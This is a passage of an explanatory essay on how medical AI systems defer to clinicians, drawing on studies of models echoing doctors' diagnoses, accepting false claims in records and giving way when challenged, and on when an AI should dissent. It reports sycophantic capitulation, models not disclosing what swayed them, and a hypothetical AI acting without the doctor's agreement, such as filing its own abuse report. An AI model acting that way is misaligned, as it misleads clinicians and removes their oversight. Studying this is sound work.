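| Share of cases in which the AI echoes | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | Probability after it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 97% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 95% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 87% |
| 100% | 1 | 80% |

A little echoing does a lot of damage. At 10%, the AI's agreement has already lost almost half its likelihood ratio.

An AI that sometimes echoes the doctor disagrees only when it is judging independently, so its disagreement is as informative as that of a fully independent AI. In this example, disagreement lowers the probability that the doctor is right from 80% to 31%, whether the AI echoes in 10% of cases or 50%. But an AI that echoes more disagrees less often, so it catches fewer errors. Out of 100 diagnoses like this one, the doctor gets about 20 wrong. An independent AI would question 18 of those, while one that echoes half the time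 would question nine. A doctor using a model that tends to echo should therefore take its objections seriously and treat its agreement as weak support.

### Second opinions on 61 published cases

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stated diagnosis changes a model's answer. They took 61 case records from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and cut each one off before the doctors' reasoning began. They tested 21 variants of eight models, such as GPT-5 set to do more or less reasoning before it answers.

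Each variant listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then with an expert's list attached, and then with a misleading one. The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The models had instructions to analyze the case themselves and not to mimic the clinician.

The models still moved towards the clinician. They named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs when working alone and in 93.5% when given the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 92 lists that 28 real clinicians had written about six other cases, and the share of runs with at least three matching diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

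On average, the correct diagnosis appeared in the models' answers 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's list and 5.4 points less often with the misleading list. The fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants and ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

The models gained 20 points from good doctors' lists and lost 5 from bad ones, but most of the gain could be of no use to the doctor. The expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score by copying it. Doctors most need help when their own list omits the correct diagnosis, and that is when the models got worse. In 25 of the 92 real lists, the clinician had missed both the correct diagnosis and steps needed to find it.

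The misled models were still useful. GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs without the misleading list and in 65.1% with it. A doctor who had missed the diagnosis would therefore have seen it on GPT-5's list about two times in three.

The misleading lists also contained 246 next steps that physicians rated as harmful, from mild harm to death. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. These percentages include steps that a model would have recommended anyway, so they overstate how much the models copied from the lists. For example, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps, although seeing the clinician's list barely increased its overlap with those steps.

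Lopez and colleagues distinguish this copying from ordinary sycophancy. A doctor can see that a chatbot is agreeing when it writes "you're right", but can't see that an item on its list came from the doctor's own note.

### False advice in discharge notes

A mistake in the record can have a similar effect. In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large test of this in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, and compared the altered notes with health myths from Reddit and short scenarios written by physicians. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one altered note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The summary *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, but the press release from Mount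 Sinai, where the study's leaders work, mentions nine models and over a million prompts.

The models had to identify whether the text contained anything false. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that they accepted about 32% of the fabricated claims overall, including almost 47% of those in discharge notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that how a claim is written matters more for these models than whether it is correct.

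That conclusion goes further than this comparison allows, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Many web pages debunk popular Reddit myths, but probably nobody had written about a recommendation that two physicians had just made up. To isolate the effect of the writing, the researchers would have had to put the same false claim in both the notes and the posts.

In another part of the study, the researchers presented each claim with a neutral prompt and with prompts built around ten common fallacies. Most of the fallacies lowered the models' acceptance rate or changed it little. An appeal to popularity cut it to about one in eight, while an appeal to authority, such as a "senior clinician" endorsing the recommendation, raised it. Because the claim itself stayed the same, this increase is better evidence that the models were responding to the doctor's standing.

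### When the doctor argues back

Lopez and colleagues also asked each model to choose a final diagnosis, then had a simulated doctor disagree and give reasons. The doctor argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Accepted a correct diagnosis | Abandoned a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
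| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 nearly always ended up with the doctor's answer, so their agreement is no evidence that the doctor is right. Most of the other models were at least somewhat selective about when they gave way. In 20 of the 21 variants, a plausible alternative was more persuasive than one the evidence contradicted.

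Whether the doctor was more persuasive when giving reasons depended on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the doctor merely asserted the alternative, and 45.7% of the time when the doctor argued for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, giving way to 73.9% of assertions and 42.9% of arguments. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat an assertion as an authoritative judgement, though they did not test this.

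Models also give way to suggestions that don't come from a doctor. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models with a "stick-or-switch" method. A model first chooses between the right answer to a medical question and one wrong answer. The tester then offers the other wrong answers one at a time, and each time the model must keep its answer or switch. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the models averaged 57.4% correct when they saw all the options at once, but on average they chose the right answer and kept it throughout the conversation on only 41.0% of questions. GPT-5.2 fell only slightly, from 90.5% to 89.8%.

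To test whether models accept good corrections, Guo and colleagues first had them choose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". When a model correctly chose "none of the above", they offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. On difficult cases from the JAMA journals, GPT-5.2 took the right answer 92.9% of the time and the wrong one 20.1% of the time. GPT-4o took the right answer 94.4% of the time and the wrong one 53.0% of the time.

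The open model Qwen3 32B accepted both at the same rate, 47.2%. Guo and colleagues call this "blind switching" and suspect that models like it are simply agreeing with the user. But a model that did so would switch nearly every time, and 47.2% looks more like random choice. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have led some of them to guess.

### Who is speaking, and with what evidence

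*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim, in 1.2 million trials. The trials varied whether the user was a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and whether the user made the false claim with the question or after the model had answered correctly.

The models endorsed the claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question and in 7.0% when it came as a challenge. These rates are far below those Lopez and colleagues reported, perhaps because the questions were simpler, such as how many people have a given disease. Compared with a challenge from a layperson, the odds that a model endorsed the claim were 2.62 times as high when the challenge came from a physician, 2.19 times as high for a medical student, and only 1.23 times as high for a nurse. An experienced nurse often knows more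 than a student, so these odds do not seem to match expertise very closely.

The effect of fake evidence depended on when the user presented it. Citing several invented sources with the question raised the rate at which models gave in from 2.0% to 3.1%, but citing them in a later challenge lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models and found that the models devoted more of it to assessing the user's claim when they had already answered. This may be how they caught more of the fakes.

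Linzmayer and Elhadad added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a plain statement that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% of the time after the plain statement. Two open models also chose it more often after the plain statement.

The effect depended heavily on the source of the statement. A plain statement from an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than with no added sentence. The increase was 53 points with no particular source and only 4 with a patient as the source. Part of the effect may be an artefact of the format, since a sentence after an exam question saying which option is correct looks a lot like an answer key. But that would not explain why the patient's statement had so little effect.

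The model also rarely mentioned what had influenced its answers. In the part of the study that checked this, 87% of GPT-5.4's answers did not mention the plain statement, and 61% of those answers were wrong. A doctor who saw only one of these answers could not have known that a line in the record had decided it.

By contrast, the specialist label barely affected the newer models in Tang and Lin's experiments. Those models were given the relevant evidence, whereas Linzmayer and Elhadad's had to rely on their training. A speaker's standing may well matter less when the model can check the claim, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

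Tang and Lin add that extra deference doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the dissenter gave no reasons, GPT-4o-mini was 5.2 points less accurate if the dissenter was labeled a specialist than if the dissenter was anonymous, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.4 points more accurate with the label. The number of changed answers therefore doesn't measure how much harm the changes did.

### Why models give way

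The usual explanation is that models are trained on human approval. If people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, reinforcement learning will reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Lopez and colleagues blame training designed for consumer chatbots, and Guo and colleagues suspect the same. Neither team compared models before and after such training, so their results can't confirm it. Ping and colleagues cite more direct evidence, from research suggesting that training a model to be warm or agreeable makes it more sycophantic.

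*When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models often comply with illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge to identify the flaw. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with more than 30 billion parameters typically accepted under 25% of the false claims, compared with over 45% for models below 10 billion. But Guo and colleagues found that larger models could still become much less accurate when wrong suggestions came one at a time.

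Models may also have learned to give more weight to claims written in clinical language. A sentence in a discharge note is far more likely to be true than a health tip on Reddit, so learning to predict both could lead a model to treat them differently. This fails when a doctor makes a mistake, because the mistake is written in the same professional prose as the rest of the note.

Long conversations give a model more chances to slip. If a model resists each wrong suggestion with probability s, and the suggestions are independent, it will resist all T of them with probability

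sᵀ

A model that has a 95% chance of keeping its answer after each suggestion would keep it through four suggestions only 81% of the time. This cumulative effect probably accounts for much of the loss Guo and colleagues measured, since a model that switched to a wrong answer had no chance to switch back.

Ping and colleagues found that a single challenge was more effective at making models give in than a false claim in the question, but the reason is unclear. Models that gave in had often re-examined their own earlier answer. When this took up more than 40% of a model's written reasoning, the model gave in about 77% of the time. Self-doubt may have caused the model to give in, but a model already changing its answer would also write more about its earlier one. SycEval, an earlier study that Ping and colleagues cite, found more sycophancy when the false claim came with the question, so it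 is not settled which approach makes models give in more often.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for the doctor to ask the model before giving an opinion, so that its first answer can't echo the doctor's view. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform easily. It works less well when the software also supplies the patient's record, which may already contain an earlier doctor's diagnosis.

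A doctor who does give an opinion can also tell the model they are unsure of it. Lopez and colleagues put a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's list. With this statement, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 regained most of what it had lost. All three models still benefited from an expert's list. Telling the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician had similar effects.

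The warnings also greatly reduced repetition of mildly and moderately harmful steps, but didn't reliably reduce repetition of the most dangerous ones. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without any warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one, depending on the warning. In practice, doctors who are confidently wrong won't volunteer that they are unsure. A hospital could add such a statement automatically, but the researchers didn't test whether the warnings would make a model too resistant to changing its answer when challenged.

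Running the same question many times helps filter out errors that a model copies only occasionally. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that remained from 32.1% to 5.3%, averaged across the models. The filter also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps. It can't remove an error that a model copies nearly every time, and GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

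The clearest drawback of more reasoning is that it makes the model harder to correct. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 abandoned far fewer correct diagnoses but also rejected most of the doctor's good corrections. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the doctor is right when the two disagree. If the doctor is right in 30% of disagreements and the model in the rest, GPT-5 loses a net of about 6 correct answers per 100 disagreements without reasoning and gains about 4 with it. If the doctor is right in 60%, it gains 34 without reasoning and only 13 with it. The two versions do equally well when the doctor is right about 40% of the time. A hospital might therefore want reasoning switched on for trainees and off for specialists, though specialists would then get less protection when they are wrong.

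Giving a model the right answer only slightly reduces how often it gives way. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the models' instructions, as a retrieval system might, the models gave in to 6.3% of challenges, compared with 7.8% without it. Tang and Lin tested an instruction to change answers only when the evidence justified it. This cut harmful changes from 171 to 76 when the dissenter gave no reasons, but it was less effective when the dissenter gave an argument.

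A second model can also check the first for signs of influence. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a checking model told what to look for caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others when it could read an open model's full reasoning. With only the final answers, it caught at most 32%. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their leading models' full reasoning, so a hospital that uses those models could apply only the weaker check.

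### When nobody has the answer key

All these experiments rely on cases where the researchers think they know the right answer. Tang and Lin dropped questions whose answer was "maybe", and Ping and colleagues needed a single verified answer to each question. Like the tests with simulated patients, these experiments could not be run unchanged on chronic Lyme disease.

One result suggests that models might give way less easily when a diagnosis is contested. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, put ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under increasing pressure to change their answers. Every model gave way more easily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. But those cases were ambiguous because they were hard, not because specialists disagreed about whether the disease exists. The answer formats also differed, and models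 may change a single-letter answer more readily than a written paragraph.

Two other results point the opposite way. Lopez and colleagues found that plausible alternatives persuade models more than weak ones, and both sides of a contested diagnosis can usually support a plausible argument with real papers. Guo and colleagues found that models have particular trouble defending "none of the above". GPT-5.2 kept a correct diagnosis to the end in 76.2% of the JAMA cases, but kept "none of the above" in only 49.0% when that was correct. The paper slightly overstates the contrast by measuring both figures against the models' accuracy on ordinary questions. For a patient who is still exhausted a year after treatment for Lyme disease, the best answer may well be that nobody knows the cause. If models treat that answer like "none of the above", it would be the one they are most likely to drop when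 a doctor proposes something more definite.

Researchers could measure deference on a contested diagnosis without deciding who is right. They would give a model the same patient's record twice, once with a note from a doctor who suspects persistent *Borrelia* infection and once with a note from a doctor who rejects it. The notes would not differ in their findings. If the model recommended antibiotics in 60% of runs with the first note and 10% with the second, the doctors' opinions would account for the 50-point difference, whether or not the infection had persisted. None of the studies above ran this comparison on a contested diagnosis.

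Even a model that passed that test could share an IDSA doctor's mistakes if it had learned about Lyme disease largely from IDSA specialists' papers, and its agreement would then be weaker evidence than a ratio of 9 suggests. When an ILADS clinician asks the same model, its tendency to follow the majority view in its training text conflicts with its tendency to agree with the clinician, and no one seems to have measured which is usually stronger.

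The stakes are probably highest for abusive head trauma. Suppose a paediatrician writes "findings concerning for abuse" in a baby's record, and the hospital's AI reads the note and lists abuse first. If the child-protection team treats the AI's answer as a second opinion, it counts one doctor's suspicion twice. The team could reduce this risk by running the AI on the scans and test results before anyone records a suspicion, and by keeping that first answer on file.

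## When the AI's view displaces the clinician's

A hospital's AI can also push aside a doctor who was right. Suppose the paediatrician believes the parents when they say that the baby fell off a sofa, but the AI reads the scans and rates abuse as more likely. It could then do any of three things:

- It could dissent, by telling her that it disagrees and why, and leave the decision with her.
- It could persuade her, so that she changes her diagnosis.
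- It could act without her agreement, for example by sending its own report to the child-protection authorities.

An AI often does no harm by changing a clinician's mind. If it points out a healing rib fracture that she missed, and she changes her mind because of the fracture, she has used her own judgement. The AI's judgement displaces hers when she changes her mind because the AI sounded confident. Her notes might look the same in both cases, so researchers usually have to study what doctors do when the AI is wrong.

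### How doctors respond to advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 46 physicians who treat skin disease. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer from an AI tool called CORA and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

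The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from physicians reconsidering their answers. But in 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, and the published figures imply that none of those physicians then reached the right answer. CORA's advice therefore probably accounts for most of the gain.

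In 171 decisions, only CORA was right, and the physicians switched to its answer in 64% of them. In another 48, only the physician was right, and the physicians kept their own answer in 65%. The physicians did not follow CORA blindly, but they behaved very differently when they thought a citation supported its answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched when only CORA was right | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
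|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The numbers in the last column are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources generously. Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible, because a passage about the right disease and drug can seem to prove a claim even when it contains no evidence for it.

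Using a medical AI on a contested diagnosis should worry anyone, because both sides have published papers. On chronic Lyme disease, for example, an AI could support either answer with real, relevant citations.

Explanations don't reliably protect doctors from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* recommends measuring an AI's persuasiveness separately from its correctness.

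### Warning lights and the order of opinions

One remedy is to tell doctors when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the cases.

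One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The ratings came from averaging the output of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The true effect could be quite small, but a warning that takes a doctor two seconds can be worthwhile even if it helps only a little. However, the traffic light is itself an AI opinion. Three models can catch a planted error because it contradicts what all of them learned. On a contested diagnosis, they have learned from much the same text, so the light might well turn green for the majority view and red for the minority view, regardless of which is right.

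Another remedy is to change the order in which the clinician and the AI give their views. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some read the AI's analysis before forming their own. The others wrote down their answers first, then gave them to the AI with the case.

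Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources such as PubMed, 82% when they saw the AI's view second and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference between seeing it first and second could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw it first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that saw it second (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). In the group that saw it second, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

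An AI that gives its opinion after the doctor may also be repeating the doctor's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, compared with 3% when it had not.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, including the rash of Lyme disease. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it before making their own diagnosis did worse than those who saw it afterward.

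The two trials don't really conflict. Working alone, the AI scored 87% on Everett's cases, well above the unaided clinicians, so clinicians who relied on it usually did better. On a contested diagnosis, nobody knows whether relying on the AI helps. The safest arrangement is probably for the doctor to write down her view and the AI to analyse the case separately, before either is given the other's answer. Xu's doctor-first group worked this way, because the AI that read the photographs was never given the doctors' answers.

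### When the AI's label shapes later evidence

An AI's classification can also affect how doctors interpret what happens next. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which doctors treated patients who had a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and others as less sensitive.

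In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, patients healed just as often without the treatment, and the doctors made the same mistake. They did no better than members of the public had done in an earlier study.

Digital Health Insights calls this "professional laziness", which seems unfair. Viñas attributes it to a causal illusion, the mistaken belief that one event caused another, which careful people can have too. The doctors also knew nothing about the invented disease except what they learned from the AI and the results, so the effect may be smaller in a specialist's clinic.

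The same thing could easily happen with chronic Lyme disease. Suppose an AI tells a doctor that a patient is probably still infected, the doctor prescribes antibiotics, and the patient feels better. Patients on placebo also improved in the retreatment trials, so the improvement is weak evidence of infection. But the doctor may take it as confirmation, and no later test will correct the mistake.

### Patients who arrive convinced

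Sometimes the AI persuades the patient instead of advising the doctor. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes people who come to an appointment sure of a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis. The doctor then has to work out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of the chatbot's answer.

The evidence comes from the other half of Xu's study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In this experiment, the researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, with help from an AI that classified 10 of every 12 images correctly.

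| What the AI showed | Change in accuracy when it was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its verdict and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| The same, with a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation added 4.8 points to the benefit of a right verdict and 6.5 points to the harm from a wrong one. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, explanations would beat bare verdicts only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right far more often than that on moles, where a biopsy can check the diagnosis, but nobody can say whether a chatbot would be on chronic Lyme disease.

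Columbia's article says that doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale, and attributes this to their clinical experience. That may be partly right, since medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But the doctors had a much harder task than the public, and without the AI their first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

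When a patient is convinced she has a contested diagnosis, her doctor has a harder job because there is no biopsy to point to. If the doctor dismisses the chatbot's view, the patient may just go to a clinic that agrees with it. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, thinks a good health AI would prepare patients to tell the doctor what they noticed, what they learned, what is still uncertain and what they want to ask. The doctor could then discuss these points with the patient instead of having to argue against a conclusion she has already reached.

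### The case for letting the AI prevail

So far this section has treated displacement as a danger, but if the AI is the better judge, patients might benefit from it. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and three co-authors argued roughly this in *JAMA* in August 2026. Their reasoning, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports it, has three steps:

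1. Language models already do better than doctors at several tasks, including diagnosis.
2. When an AI working alone is consistently better than people, adding a person to correct it makes the results worse.
3. So for some tasks, patients will do best if the AI works without a doctor's supervision.

For the first step, the essay cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so 15.9% of the time on 302 of the same cases. For the second, it cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

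The essay offers two explanations for that loss. Experts tend to distrust an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and doctors who rely on AI may lose skills they need to check it.

Chanda's figures support the argument. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while physicians using their judgement were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by always copying CORA. At least one of the two was right in 94% of decisions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have done better than both.

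The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both say that AI should support doctors, not replace them, but this is a policy position and doesn't answer the evidence. One of the essay's authors runs a health-AI company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. Readers should know this, but it isn't enough to answer the evidence either. A better reply is that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that some of the comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

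A more basic reply for contested diagnoses is that these studies score cases with settled answers. The researchers could conclude that o3 beat the internists because they had a final diagnosis for each case that they accepted as correct. The second step of the argument applies only where the AI is known to be better, which nobody can establish for a contested diagnosis. High scores on settled cases are some evidence of general skill, but they can hide failures on cases where the majority is mistaken.

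This objection largely does not apply to one of the essay's examples. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care. Blood sugar shows whether a dose is working, whatever the doctor or the AI thinks. This is a good reason to let an AI adjust insulin, but it does little to justify letting one decide who has chronic Lyme disease.

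### What changes when the diagnosis is contested

Without an agreed answer, nobody can find out whether the AI or the doctor was right. A hospital could audit its AI on broken wrists by checking later X-rays. If the AI overrules doctors about abusive head trauma, the hospital will have a record of the disagreements but usually no way to tell who was right in them, so it couldn't tell whether the AI was getting worse.

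A single model also repeats the same mistake across many patients. Suppose 10,000 patients have a contested illness, and 70% of doctors would choose one treatment and 30% the other. If the majority is wrong, 3,000 patients still get the better treatment. If every doctor follows one AI that has learned the majority view, none do. Those 3,000 patients gain from the AI if the majority is right, so uniformity may be better on average. But it also makes a mistake harder to notice, because doctors have no patients on the other treatment for comparison.

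The harms of the two possible errors may also fall on different people. With chronic Lyme disease, the patient bears most of the harm from either needless antibiotics or a missed treatment, so doctors can ask her which risk she would rather take. With abusive head trauma, a missed diagnosis can leave a baby with someone who may injure it again, while a false diagnosis can send an innocent parent to prison and take the baby from its family. Anyone who sets the probability at which the AI should act has to decide how many false accusations to accept for each injury prevented, and a developer has no special authority to make that choice.

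### When it is worth speaking up

An AI needs much less justification to dissent than to take over. Let p be the share of its disagreements with the doctor in which the AI is right. Let B be the harm that a heeded warning averts when the AI is right, and C the cost of a false alarm. If doctors heed every correct warning, speaking up does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

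Suppose the AI is right in 30% of its disagreements, heeding a correct warning averts 10 units of harm, and a false alarm causes 2. On average, speaking up then averts 3.0 units of harm per disagreement and causes 1.4. It would still avert more harm than it causes if the AI were right in only 17% of disagreements.

A false alarm does only 2 units of harm because the doctor can look into it and reject it. If the AI made the decision itself, nobody would reject its mistakes. Suppose that replacing the doctor's decision averts 10 units of harm when the AI is right and causes 10 units when it is wrong. The AI would be wrong in 70% of the cases in which it stepped in, so taking over would avert 3.0 units of harm and cause 7.0.

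The benefit shrinks if doctors ignore some of the correct warnings:

| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Correct warnings heeded | Harm averted | Cost of false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 3.0 | 1.4 | +1.6 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.8 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 30% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 |

Alarm fatigue occurs when doctors see so many false alarms that they start dismissing warnings unread. Suppose an AI disagrees with its doctors 100 times. In 50 cases its evidence is strong and it is right half the time, and in the other 50 its evidence is weak and it is right one time in ten. Suppose also that each correct warning the doctors heed averts 10 units of harm, and each false warning causes 2. If the AI raises all 100 disagreements, and the fatigued doctors heed 40% of the correct warnings, it averts 120 units of harm and causes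 140. If it raises only the 50 strong ones, and the doctors heed 80% of the correct warnings, it averts 200 and causes 50.

The rates at which doctors heed the AI are only illustrations, but they show why an AI can do more good by mentioning fewer of the doctor's mistakes. To choose well which ones to mention, it needs some ability to tell its strong objections from its weak ones.

Doctors may also heed warnings that are wrong. Let h be the share of correct warnings that they follow and w the share of incorrect ones. If a wrong change does as much harm as a right one averts, and we ignore the doctor's time, speaking up is worthwhile when

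p > w / (h + w)

In Chanda's figures, physicians who saw no support in the AI's citations rarely followed it when it was wrong, so it would need to be right in only about 19% of disagreements. If they did see support, it would need to be right in about 46%. If an AI always persuaded physicians, whether or not it was right, h and w would both be 1 and the threshold would be 50%, the same as if it made the decisions itself.

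Nobody can measure p for a contested diagnosis, but the thresholds still help. It is fairly easy to believe that an AI that reports the trials accurately is right in at least one in five of its disagreements with clinicians, but it would be much harder to show that it is right in more than half.

### What good dissent contains

A good warning makes doctors more likely to follow the AI when it is right, but not when it is wrong. In the formula, it raises h without raising w. The warning therefore has to help the doctor judge the AI's objection, and four things would provide most of that help.

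- The evidence. The AI should name the finding or study behind its objection and quote the part that establishes the point. A source that is merely on the topic could persuade the doctor just as well when the AI is wrong.
- The state of professional opinion. The doctor needs to know whether the AI is reporting the guidelines, taking one side of a dispute or departing from nearly everyone.
- The AI's confidence. This tells a busy doctor which warnings to read first, provided that the AI is right more often when it claims to be more sure.
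- What would settle the case. A cheap test can end the disagreement without either side having to persuade the other. If no such test exists, the AI should say so.

Suppose the Lyme patient's doctor plans a month of intravenous ceftriaxone for her fatigue. The AI could write:

> I would reconsider the ceftriaxone. Her notes record fatigue but no swollen joint or nerve damage. Four randomised trials found that further antibiotics had little or no lasting benefit in patients like her, and some patients had serious complications. The IDSA advises against more antibiotics in these cases, while ILADS supports longer treatment. I am confident about what the trials found but much less sure what is causing her fatigue. I suggest checking her joints and nerves, because a clear abnormality could change my advice. No available test can show whether bacteria have survived, but blood tests might find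 another cause.

The confidence statement has two parts because only one is easy to check. Anyone can compare the AI's account of the trials with the published papers. But if it claimed to be 85% sure that no bacteria had survived, nobody could test whether such claims are right 85% of the time.

It is most important for an AI to state professional opinion when it disagrees with the profession. In the summer of 2021, an AI in England could have objected to graded exercise for a patient with ME/CFS because of weaknesses in the PACE trial, but it should also have told the doctor that NICE's published guideline still supported the therapy. Developers' policies differ on how freely a model may contradict official bodies, but a doctor about to depart from a guideline should at least know that she is doing so.

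### What the law requires

American law distinguishes between advising a doctor and replacing her judgement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 statute exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that on 6 January 2026 the agency revised its 2022 guidance on the exemption. The agency replaced the revised version on 29 January.

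FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance on how the agency reads the statute. To be exempt from regulation as a device, software must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for that review. Nor does software that analyses medical images, so an AI that read the baby's scans would be a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products.

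Losing the exemption doesn't make software illegal. It means that the FDA has authority over it as a device.

The guidance recommends that exempt software describe its sources, how its developers tested it, and what is known and unknown about the individual patient. These items cover much of what good dissent should contain, but they don't include telling the clinician that specialists disagree.

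A contested diagnosis also makes one part of the guidance hard to apply. Software should normally offer the doctor several options, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules against software that offers only one if only one is clinically appropriate. A developer who sided with the IDSA could say that refusing more antibiotics was the only appropriate option for the Lyme patient, but ILADS would disagree.

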